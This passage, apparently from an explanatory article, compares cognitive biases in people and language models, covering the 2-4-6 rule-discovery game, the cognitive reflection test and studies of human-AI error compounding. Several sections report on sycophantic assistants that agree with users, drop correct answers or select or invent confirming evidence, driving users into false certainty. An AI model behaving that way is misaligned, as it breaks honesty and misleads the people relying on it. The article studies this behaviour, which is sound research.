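# Cognitive biases shared by people and language models, and what happens when the two reason together

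## What the claim of shared and compounding biases says

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure, in a known direction, from a stated standard of good judgement. Someone who routinely overestimates the chance of a rare disease is biased, whereas someone whose estimates scatter evenly above and below the truth is only imprecise. Psychologists have catalogued such biases in people since the early 1970s. More recently, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Models make some of the same errors as people, avoid others, and in a few cases err in the opposite direction. When applied to a model, "bias" describes a pattern in its answers and implies nothing about what happens inside it.

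Hundreds of millions of people now consult assistants built on language models while working out what to think or do. Some researchers conclude from the overlap in errors that if a person and a model are biased in the same direction, each will confirm the other's mistake, and the person will reason worse than they would have alone. Whether that happens depends on what it means for a person and a model to share a bias, and on what people do with the answers they get.

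### Shortcuts in human judgement

People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) opens with this example. The rule works fairly well because more distant objects in any one scene look less sharp. But people overestimate distances in haze, which blurs every outline, and underestimate them in very clear air. A heuristic is a shortcut of this kind, usually good enough but liable to fail in predictable circumstances. A bias is the consistent error in one direction that results when it fails. Tversky and Kahneman thought heuristics "quite useful" in general, despite the errors they cause.

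Many psychologists explain biases with dual-process theory, which contrasts fast, effortless intuition ("System 1") with slow, effortful deliberation ("System 2"). De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, illustrates it with two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. A player who draws a red marble wins a prize. The small tray offers a 10% chance of winning and the large one 9%, yet people often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. On the standard account, most people intuitively compare the number of red marbles and never go on to deliberate, which would lead them to compare the proportions.

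Psychologists dispute this picture. De Neys, one of its critics, accepts that people can think quickly or slowly, but sees no solid basis for assuming that intuition cannot produce the correct answer in problems like this one. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had earlier defended the theory in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), arguing that fast processes supply default answers that slower reasoning can override. The newest evidence goes against a sharp division. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (2026), Forst and Glöckner told 128 people to decide either intuitively or deliberately. The instructions changed how long people took and how conscious the decision felt, but a single computational model could account for both kinds of decision. The dispute matters here because writers on AI often describe language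 models as machines with a System 1 and no System 2. If the two systems are only a rough description of people, the comparison cannot explain much about models.

### How developers make an assistant

A language model begins as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers give it an enormous quantity of text, most of it by human writers, and have it predict each next word (strictly, word fragment) from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next words more probable. After trillions of predictions, the program can continue almost any text plausibly. The procedure doesn't distinguish sound reasoning in the text from popular misconceptions, so if people who write about a puzzle usually get it wrong, the usual wrong answer is a likely continuation.

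Such a program answers questions poorly, since a plausible continuation of one question may be another question. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, first on example conversations and then on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model on those choices to score new answers roughly as the raters would, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

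Approval is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Raters reward clear and helpful answers, but they may also reward answers that agree with them or confident answers they cannot check. Training on approval can therefore lead to sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a sycophantic assistant might praise a weak business plan or drop a correct answer once the user objects. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that text prediction itself can also lead to sycophancy, because a reply that accepts a strong assumption in a question is often a more probable continuation than one that contests it.

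Since 2024, developers have added a training stage that produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. This should reduce errors that careful reasoning would expose. It has less effect on questions whose answers can't be checked this way, such as whether a business partner is trustworthy.

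### What it can mean to share a bias

"People and models have the same bias" can mean that their errors point in the same direction, that they go wrong on the same questions, or that their errors have the same cause. A shared direction is the easiest to show and proves the least. Two doctors may both diagnose a disease too often but in different patients, so each could catch many of the other's false alarms. If they err on the same patients, a second opinion loses its value. A shared cause matters mostly for choosing a remedy, since a lesson in statistics may help a doctor but can't help a program whose errors come from its training data.

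A person and a model can err in the same direction for different reasons. Suppose a patient in Europe and a screening tool used there both overestimate the chance that the patient has dengue fever. The patient sees that the symptoms fit but forgets that dengue is very rare in Europe, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. The tool overestimates the chance because its developers trained it on records from an outbreak, when dengue was common.

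von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, built an experiment on this pairing. Forty-six people in Britain judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, saw a tool's suggestion, and could then revise their answer. Each participant worked through 60 patients with a tool that had learned from balanced data and 60 with one that had learned mostly from dengue cases. Both were conventional classifiers rather than language models, and the experimenters arranged for half of each tool's suggestions to be wrong. Advice from the balanced tool lowered the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by about a fifth. Skewed training data doubled those odds after advice.

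The participants' own bias turned out to be weak, however. Before any advice, they already chose dengue less often than a cold, and the diseases they failed to tell apart by frequency were colds and influenza. So the experiment is better evidence that skewed advice can create an error than that it can worsen an existing one. Participants using the skewed tool also chose dengue more often over time in their guesses before each suggestion. The paper interprets this as two biases reinforcing each other, but it fits equally well with people simply learning the tool's pattern.

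### The claim in four premises

*From Consumption to Reflection* (Rosenbacke et al., 2026) states the claim plainly: "When humans and models share these tendencies, their errors compound." The tendencies are relying on intuitive shortcuts, confusing a description with the thing described, and preferring coherence to falsification. This last tendency means favoring the answer that best fits what one already believes or has said, rather than looking for evidence that would show it to be wrong.

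The step from sharing to compounding is longer than that sentence makes it look. It needs four premises:

1. People have the bias.
2. Current models have it.
3. The person and the model err together, on the same questions.
4. Their exchange passes the error on instead of exposing it.

Psychologists have decades of evidence for many human biases, but evidence about models goes out of date much faster. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) says that models reproduce the range of human biases, often in exaggerated form, and that many of these biases grow from one generation of models to the next. Most of its material concerns social bias, such as prejudice by race, gender, weight or dialect. For biases in reasoning, it relies on a few papers published between 2023 and 2025, including a study of GPT-3, a 2020 model that predates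 both assistants and reasoning models. GPT-3's errors are weak evidence about newer models that developers have trained to check their working.

Whether an exchange passes on an error depends on how people treat advice. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes two opposite failures. People may defer to a system uncritically (automation bias) or reject advice that is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Experiments have found both. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a hiring study in which participants copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly but pushed back when the bias was extreme. In the dengue experiment, 39 of the 46 participants mostly kept to their own judgement when the tool was skewed, and so also ignored much of its correct advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports experiments with non-experts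 on a simulated medical task. A warning made participants adopt less of an AI system's bias, and there was no sign that it mattered whether the system raised false alarms or missed cases.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues extend the claim beyond a single conversation. They argue that biased answers shape people's decisions, that those decisions affect the text and feedback developers use to train the next model, and that each generation of models is therefore more biased than the last. Their hiring study supports the first step, from model to person. They cite no experiment that follows a bias through the whole cycle, and bias could grow across generations for other reasons, including changes in how developers train models.

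### The Rose-Frame

The fullest statement of the claim is the Rose-Frame, which Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors at Lund University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine set out in 2025 and revised in April 2026. The name is short for "Realistic Ontology, Strong Epistemology". Ontology concerns what exists, and epistemology concerns what people believe about it and with what justification. In the frame, Rosenbacke and colleagues name three traps that they think language models inherit from human writing and then amplify.

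The trap of map and territory is mistaking a description for the thing described, as when a user takes a fluent paragraph for an established fact. The trap of intuition and reason is mistaking a quick impression for a considered judgement. The trap of conflict and confirmation is taking agreement as proof. Rosenbacke and colleagues call it "false confirmation" when the user and the model agree and both are wrong. They describe a hypothetical physician who falls into all three traps at once. The physician receives a confident recommendation from a diagnostic tool, treats a probability as a certainty, and accepts the recommendation without checking for contraindications. The consultation feels smooth and professional to the physician throughout.

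The confirmation trap has support in older psychology. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people are more confident in a prediction when the evidence agrees. They also noted that evidence agrees most often when it is redundant, which is when it adds least to accuracy. An assistant that echoes the user's assumption supplies redundant evidence of this kind.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer three case studies to support their overall claim. In the first, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a conversation with the company's chatbot LaMDA in 2022 and argued that it was sentient. Rosenbacke and colleagues trace how emotional language and mutual reassurance deepened his belief. The second is the statement "I want to be alive" from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which many people took for a real desire as it spread through social media and the press. For the third, they asked ChatGPT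 4 where to find an endangered species called the Atlas Sheep. No such species exists, but the model's answer described about 10,000 of them living in the mountains of Morocco and Algeria.

These cases illustrate the traps well but do little to test the claim. Lemoine's case shows a person misreading a model, but not that the model had the same bias. In the Sydney case, the error passed mostly from one human to another. In the sheep case, the false premise was planted deliberately, so nobody was deceived, and the model may have confused the animal with the Barbary sheep, which has a similar name and does live in those mountains. None of the cases includes a comparison with people who reasoned without a model. The frame is presented as a tool for diagnosing misinterpretation, not for predicting what models will do, and *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) concedes that the evidence for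 models blurring fact and guesswork is "somewhat weaker" than the evidence for people.

Rosenbacke and colleagues are less convincing about reasoning models. They call the written steps "surface-level simulations", produced after the model has already settled on its answer. As an example, they note that asking a model to explain why the sky is blue in two steps or ten changes the explanation but not the answer. However, a model can recall why the sky is blue without working anything out. On difficult problems in mathematics and programming, where the answer depends on the steps, models that write them out do far better than models that must answer at once. This objection doesn't affect their narrower warning that written steps may be an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer, and that seeing them may make a user less careful.

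### Errors that grow and errors that cancel

*Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) uses a more neutral term, "compound human-AI bias", for any interaction between a person's biases and a system's, and explicitly allows that the two may diminish or amplify each other. The term therefore covers both the skewed tool that steered people toward dengue and the balanced one that steered them away from it.

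Compounding means that a person errs more with a model than alone, or that an error grows as it passes between them. Offsetting means that the person errs less with the model than alone. Complementarity is stricter than offsetting and requires the two together to do better than either alone.

A set of medical figures shows the difference. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, reanalysed a study in which 109 doctors judged whether images of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole, first unaided and, at least two weeks later, with an image classifier that explained its verdicts. Their counts give these shares of correct diagnoses:

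| | All 109 doctors | 15 most accurate | 20 least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 66% | 87% | 47% |
| Classifier alone | 80% | 81% | 76% |
| Doctors with the classifier | 73% | 81% | 64% |

As a group, the doctors became more accurate with the classifier's help, which is offsetting. They still did worse than the classifier alone, so there was no complementarity, which would have required accuracy above 80%. The most accurate doctors went from 26 errors to 38, which counts as compounding, though the classifier may not have caused all of the increase. Each of them had judged only about 14 images, and doctors who score unusually well on so few tend to do a little worse the next time, whatever help they get. The same effect inflates the gain among the least accurate doctors.

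The counts also show how often false confirmation occurred. Doctor and classifier were both wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with the 6.6% expected if their errors were unrelated. The doctors kept their wrong diagnosis in 87% of those cases, but in only 45% of the cases where the classifier was right and disagreed with them. The doctors' overall accuracy still improved, because the classifier was right much more often than they were.

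Testing the claim for any one bias therefore requires comparing people alone, models alone, and people with a model's help, preferably on the same task. The cases below cover whichever of these conditions experimenters have measured, beginning with a number puzzle from 1960.

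## Finding the rule behind 2-4-6: testing a guess by looking for agreement

An experimenter tells a player that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule. To discover it, the player proposes other sets of three numbers, or triples, and the experimenter says whether each one follows the rule. Many players suspect the rule is even numbers rising by two, so they try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, are told that both fit, and soon announce their guess. The guess is wrong because the experimenter's rule is any three numbers in increasing order.

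The psychologist Peter Wason invented this game to see how people test their own ideas. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) connected it with the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that scientists should try to falsify their hypotheses. Popper reasoned that agreeing cases can never prove a general law, because the next case may break it, but one contrary case can refute it. Wason wanted to know whether intelligent adults spontaneously try to falsify their own hypotheses in a task that doesn't look scientific.

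### What 29 students did

Twenty-nine psychology undergraduates took part, one at a time. They wrote down each triple with their reason for choosing it, and announced a rule once they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, they continued, for up to 45 minutes in total. Six students were right on their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule.

Wason classed each triple as compatible or incompatible with the reasons the student had given so far, depending on whether it fit them. Before first announcing a rule, the six successful students averaged 1.79 incompatible triples for every compatible one. The 22 unsuccessful students averaged 0.24, and 15 of them proposed no incompatible triples. The unsuccessful students also stopped sooner, after an average of about four triples, compared with eight for the successful students.

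An incompatible triple can refute a player's guess, but only if the answer is yes. A player who believes the rule is "rising by two" and proposes 6-4-2 is told no, as expected, and has no reason to change the belief. If the player proposes 1-4-9 instead, the answer is yes, which refutes the belief because those numbers fit the rule without rising by two.

One 19-year-old student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, then announced that each number is two more than the last. That was wrong, so she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Her next two rules were that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and that the same number is added each time. She found the real rule after 17 minutes, when she tried 1-4-9. She was one of three students who announced the same rule several times in different words. Wason compared this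 to magical thinking, in which people assume that a failed spell was mispronounced.

He also considered the kinder explanation that students who knew number-series puzzles, which have one accepted answer, had assumed that only one rule could fit 2-4-6. That might account for the 13 who announced a single wrong rule, ten of whom got it right next time. It doesn't explain the nine who announced two or more wrong rules, because they had learned from their first wrong answer that more than one rule fitted.

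### When looking for agreement is sensible

A positive test checks a case that should come out "yes" if the current guess is right, and a negative test checks one that should come out "no". People's preference for positive tests became a textbook example of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or recall evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that a positive test can also refute a guess. Whether it can depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. The table shows this for a player who has seen 2-4-6 and guesses "rising by two".

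| Hidden rule | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers (the guess is too narrow) | 6-8-10: yes, like every other positive test | 2-4-7: yes, which refutes the guess |
| Three even numbers (guess and rule overlap) | 1-3-5: no, which refutes the guess | 4-6-2: yes, which refutes the guess |
| Consecutive even numbers (the guess is too broad) | 1-3-5: no, which refutes the guess | 2-4-7: no, like every other negative test |

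The top row describes Wason's game. He chose a rule so broad that almost any guess based on 2-4-6 would fall inside it, so positive tests could not show players that their guess was wrong. In the bottom row, a player who followed the usual advice and tried only cases that break the guess would never find out that it was wrong.

Outside the laboratory, people don't know in advance which row describes their situation, but Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are often more likely to expose a wrong guess. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 have a disease, and a guess about risk factors picks out 50 of them along with 50 healthy people. A researcher has a 50% chance of finding an error by examining someone the guess includes, and about a 0.5% chance by examining one of the other 9,900. In general, if the guess covers about as many cases as there really are, and those make up a share *p* of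 the total, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to refute the guess as a negative test. Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute it whenever *p* is below one half, and many things people try to explain, such as particular diseases, are rarer than that.

The calculation doesn't justify how Wason's unsuccessful students tested their guesses, because those guesses covered far fewer triples than the rule did. If the numbers come from a large range, about one triple in six is in increasing order, and only a tiny fraction rise by two. But the calculation does change how we should describe their error. Positive testing is a heuristic that becomes a bias when people keep using it where it can't expose their mistake.

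A 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha discuss supports this reading. The psychologist Ryan Tweney and colleagues kept Wason's rule but called the increasing triples DAX and all others MED, and asked people to find both rules. Players made even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better. They ran positive tests of both their DAX and MED guesses, and any triple they expected to be MED was also one they expected not to be DAX.

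### Language models play the game

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the game to eight language models. Three played both with and without writing out their reasoning, so the researchers count eleven models. Each game began with a triple and one of 16 hidden rules, such as "all odd" or "descending". On each of 45 turns, the model stated a guess, proposed a triple and was told whether the triple fit the rule, but not whether the guess was right. A game counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden rule. A second model judged whether guesses matched, and its judgments agreed with a human check in 99% of cases.

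The table gives results over 80 games. "Ratio" is the number of incompatible tests per compatible one, as in Wason's study. The last two columns show success with two special prompts.

| Model | Success | Ratio | Success, "think in opposites" | Success, "dual goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without written reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 29% | 13% |
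| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 0.37 | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 14% |
| *With written reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% | 0.32 | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 78% |

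All eleven ratios are below 1, so every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its own guess. Within each half of the table, models with higher ratios tended to find more rules. These results can't be compared directly with those of Wason's 29 students, 21 of whom eventually found the rule, because the students faced only one rule and learned when an announcement was wrong.

With written reasoning, all three Qwen3 models found more rules, even though their ratios fell, meaning they made fewer tests that could disprove their guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that reduced confirmation bias didn't cause the gain, but they don't establish what did. Judging by their figures for first guesses, reasoning seems to have helped the models work out what an answer implied and come up with a better guess. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B named the right rule before any test in 23% of games and found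 it later in only another 10%. With reasoning, its first guess was right in only 15% of games, but it found the rule later in another 26%. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. Qwen3-8B's first guesses improved with reasoning, but it also found more rules later, in about one game in eight instead of one in twenty. GPT-4o, which had no written reasoning, never found a rule after its first guess, despite 45 turns of answers.

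The ratio can't detect this because it is based only on which triples a model proposed, not how the model used the replies. It may also overstate how often the models that answered immediately tried to refute their guesses. These models produced about ten tokens per turn, and some of their incompatible triples may have been mistakes.

### Prompts borrowed from psychology

Both special prompts adapt methods that had helped people in the same game. "Think in opposites" instructs the model to pick one feature of an earlier triple and try a triple with the opposite feature. "Dual goal" is the DAX and MED version. In the six runs with written reasoning, the two prompts together raised average success from 42% to 56%. In the runs without written reasoning, "think in opposites" raised average success from 19% to 25%, while "dual goal" lowered it to 13%.

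The prompts usually raised the ratio too, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from that. With "think in opposites", QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% while its ratio hardly changed. In a shorter version of the game, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules to choose from. The prompt more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. They attribute this to the game being easier. It could also mean that the prompt helps mainly by suggesting new rules to consider, which a model doesn't need when it already has a list.

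Klayman and Ha's objection applies here too. One of the starting triples was 97-67-37. If the hidden rule is "all positive" and the model guesses "descending prime numbers", every positive test will get a yes. But if the hidden rule is "all prime" and the guess is "falling by 30", the positive test 90-60-30 gets a no, which refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the point but say their hidden rules are generally broad. But several, such as "all cube numbers", are very narrow, so a low ratio in their games isn't always a mistake.

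Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) make this criticism in *FALSIFYBENCH*, and they built a game to avoid the problem. Each hidden rule is a category. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a small primate, which suggest "vertebrates" or "flying animals and the like", when the rule is "animals". The first guess tends to be too narrow, and the model can discover this only by testing something outside the guess, such as an insect. In 100 games of up to 20 turns each, GPT-5.2-Chat did best of 12 models, with 75% success. The best model without written reasoning reached 41%. Across the 12, models that used a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.78).

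In this game the stronger reasoning models made fewer positive tests than the others. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, so it made nearly three negative tests for each positive one. Wason's six successful students proposed 1.79 incompatible triples for each compatible one. Among models without written reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests were positive. These results aren't directly comparable with the Qwen3 results, which seem to contradict them. Jhaveri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in size and training. Reasoning alone wasn't enough to find the rule reliably, since the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano succeeded in only 12% of games. It looks like models can lose the tendency toward positive testing with better training, and the best ones may already have lost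 most of it.

### Whether the habit carries over

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the improvement permanent. They took triples that Qwen3 models had proposed under the "think in opposites" prompt and trained Qwen3 models to propose similar ones without it. On hidden rules not used in training, Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64%. The smaller Qwen3-8B, trained on triples from the larger model, improved from 21% to 59%.

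They then tested whether the training helped on a different task. The Blicket task, which developmental psychologists designed for young children, uses a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. The player tries combinations of objects to discover which are blickets and whether the machine needs any, all or exactly one of them. After training on the triples it had produced in the number game when prompted, Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these puzzles, up from 57%. Using the prompt directly worked better, at 86%. Qwen3-8B, trained the same way, improved by only two percentage points, which could be chance.

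The mathematics test measured whether a model could recover from a mistake. After a wrong answer, the model was told it was wrong and had up to five more attempts. The training helped the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which eventually solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, a difficult school competition, up from 33% before. On a harder set, it improved from 30% to 40%. The larger model's gains were small enough to be chance, perhaps because it already solved most of the AIME problems.

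The training helped the larger model with blickets and the smaller one with mathematics, and such uneven results are weak evidence that it taught a general habit of falsification. Retrying a problem after hearing that the answer is wrong also differs from looking for evidence against an answer that seems right. The mathematics comparison lacks a model trained on ordinary triples from the number game, so it can't show whether the "opposites" material mattered or whether any extra practice would have worked as well.

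### Why agreeable examples mislead a perfect reasoner

In all these games, the player chooses the triples. But people who consult a chatbot often let it choose the evidence, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what this would do to someone who reasons perfectly. Such a person follows Bayes' rule. When they see new evidence, they raise the probability of hypotheses that made it likely and lower the probability of those that made it unlikely. The argument has four steps.

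1. The user sees a first example, *d*₀ (here 2-4-6), and gives each possible rule *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The user then picks a rule *h*\* at random according to these probabilities, and tells it to the chatbot.
2. An impartial chatbot ignores *h*\* and draws the next example, *d*₁, from the true rule. The user multiplies the probability of each rule by *p*(*d*₁ | *h*), the chance of seeing that example if the rule were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Over many examples, the true rule predicts what the user sees better than any other, so its probability approaches 1.
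3. An agreeable chatbot draws *d*₁ from *h*\*, the user's own guess. The user takes it for a draw from the true rule and updates as before. The new probability of a rule *h* is *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀), divided by the sum of the same product over all rules.
4. Now average this new probability over every guess the user might have stated and every example the chatbot might then have shown. The overall chance of seeing *d*₁ is the sum of *p*(*d*₁ | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀) over all guesses, which is exactly the sum the user divided by in step 3. The two cancel. What remains adds up to *p*(*h* | *d*₀), the probability the user started with.

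Across many users, then, average belief in each rule stays the same, however long the conversations last. But each user becomes more and more certain of a guess based on the first example alone, because the examples keep fitting what that user said.

Suppose all triples use whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the true rule is "all even". There are 50 even numbers, so 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 triples fit the rule. Only 48 of them, from 2-4-6 to 96-98-100, also fit the narrower rule "even numbers rising by two". If an example is drawn at random from the triples that fit the rule, it has a 1 in 48 chance of being 8-10-12 under the narrow rule and a 1 in 125,000 chance under the broad one. Seeing 8-10-12 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 125,000/48, or about 2,600.

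Suppose each user thinks the two rules are equally likely after seeing 2-4-6. Half tell the chatbot "even numbers rising by two" and get an example such as 8-10-12. One such example raises their confidence in that rule from 50% to 99.96%, and a second raises the odds to nearly seven million to one. The other half say "all even" and get a random even triple, such as 64-10-38, which almost certainly refutes the narrow rule. Half the users are now almost certain of the wrong rule and the rest are almost certain of the right one, so average confidence in the right rule is still 50%. An impartial chatbot would have shown everyone a random even triple, and all but about one user in 2,600 would have dropped the narrow rule at once.

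The user does the arithmetic correctly but treats an example that depended on the guess as if it were random. A user who knew how the chatbot chose would see that 8-10-12 was equally likely to appear under either rule, and would keep the same odds. Similarly, when a player in Wason's game proposes 8-10-12, the answer would be yes under either rule, so hearing yes doesn't help the player tell which rule is right.

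Knowing exactly how a chatbot chooses its replies is more useful than knowing that it might be flattering. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly and begins undecided about a claim. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. A sycophantic reply is whichever report best supports the user's opinion, even if the chatbot has to make it up. When every reply was sycophantic and the user didn't suspect it, half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

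Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true reports. Fewer users became deluded, but some still did, because the chatbot could choose facts that agreed with them. Next they simulated users who knew that some replies might be sycophantic and who used the conversation to estimate how many. These users were much harder to mislead, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they became falsely certain more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was frequent enough for them to notice and discount it. Combining both protections still left some users misled, because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

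### When a chatbot chooses the triples

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, with "all even" as the true rule and 2-4-6 as the first triple. While talking to a chatbot based on GPT-5.1-Chat, participants stated their guess at the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received a new triple from the chatbot. After two new triples, they gave their final answer. The experimenters gave the chatbot different instructions for each group.

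| Triples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about triples (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which triples to show, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. They did no worse than participants using the default chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the flattery.

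People became more confident when the examples fitted their guess and less confident when they didn't, including those who never found the rule. The increases were far smaller than in the calculation above, partly because participants were confident from the start. The average rating in the random group fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at least that high.

The evidence on discovery is weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming examples than with disconfirming ones. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The default chatbot differed significantly from the disconfirming one, though only on a one-sided test. The large gap was between the default chatbot and random examples, a comparison the researchers treated as exploratory. They also reported that the default and confirming chatbots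 were statistically equivalent for discovery, but their test allowed a difference of about 12 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's success rate.

The disconfirming examples may have done poorly because they kept too much of the guessed pattern. For someone who guesses "rising by two", the experimenters' sample reply is 2-8-14. This refutes the guess but still rises in equal steps, so it can easily lead to another guess that is too narrow, like those Wason's 19-year-old student made. A random triple such as 64-10-38 has neither the rising order nor the equal steps.

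Uneven drop-out further complicates the comparison. In the random group, 16.1% of participants left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If those who left were stuck, the random group's success rate is too high. But drop-out is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if a fifth of the random group had left without a final answer, and all of them would have failed, about 24% would still have found the rule, four times the default chatbot's rate.

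A more serious limitation for the claim that the biases compound is that nobody did the task without a chatbot. The experiment shows that people were more confident, and probably right less often, when the chatbot offered examples that agreed with their guess than when it offered random ones. It can't show that they did worse than they would have alone, since many might have proposed 8-10-12 anyway. Wason's students aren't a suitable comparison because they had a different rule, chose their own triples and could take 45 minutes.

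## Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

People need new evidence to discover their mistake in Wason's game, but not in the cognitive reflection test, a set of three short problems that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the best known, someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

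In the second problem, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the solver has to work out when it covers half the lake. The tempting answer is day 24, but the patch doubles daily, so it covers half the lake one day before it covers all of it, on day 47.

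In the original study, 3,428 people answered 41% of the problems correctly. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) cite that figure in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* and found a similar one, 38%, when they gave 455 people new problems of the same three types. Those 455 people gave the tempting answer 55% of the time. It accounted for nearly nine in ten of their errors, which makes this a bias and not just poor arithmetic.

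### How GPT models stopped giving the tempting answer

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new problems because models had probably seen the originals, with their solutions, in training. They tested a series of OpenAI models on the new problems, and later tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 as well.

| | Correct | Tempting answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
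| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The earliest models rarely gave the tempting answer because their language comprehension was poor. GPT-1, for example, answered one problem with "a lot". The bias appeared in the larger versions of GPT-3, which gave the tempting answer more often than people did, and it largely disappeared with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, which older models didn't. To see how much this mattered, the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the questions for GPT-3. The share of its answers that were tempting but wrong fell from 80% to 29%, but other mistakes replaced many of these, and only 28% of its answers were correct. When told to answer as briefly as possible without explanation, GPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems.

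Another test suggests how a model could do well on these problems without checking its answers. When the researchers put solved examples before each question, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the machine problems after two examples, and from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems after seven. Each type can be solved with a simple rule, such as subtracting one day from the total for doubling problems. A model that has learned the rule gets the right answer, but it may be no better at resisting tempting wrong answers to other kinds of question.

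### A fast model that passes the test

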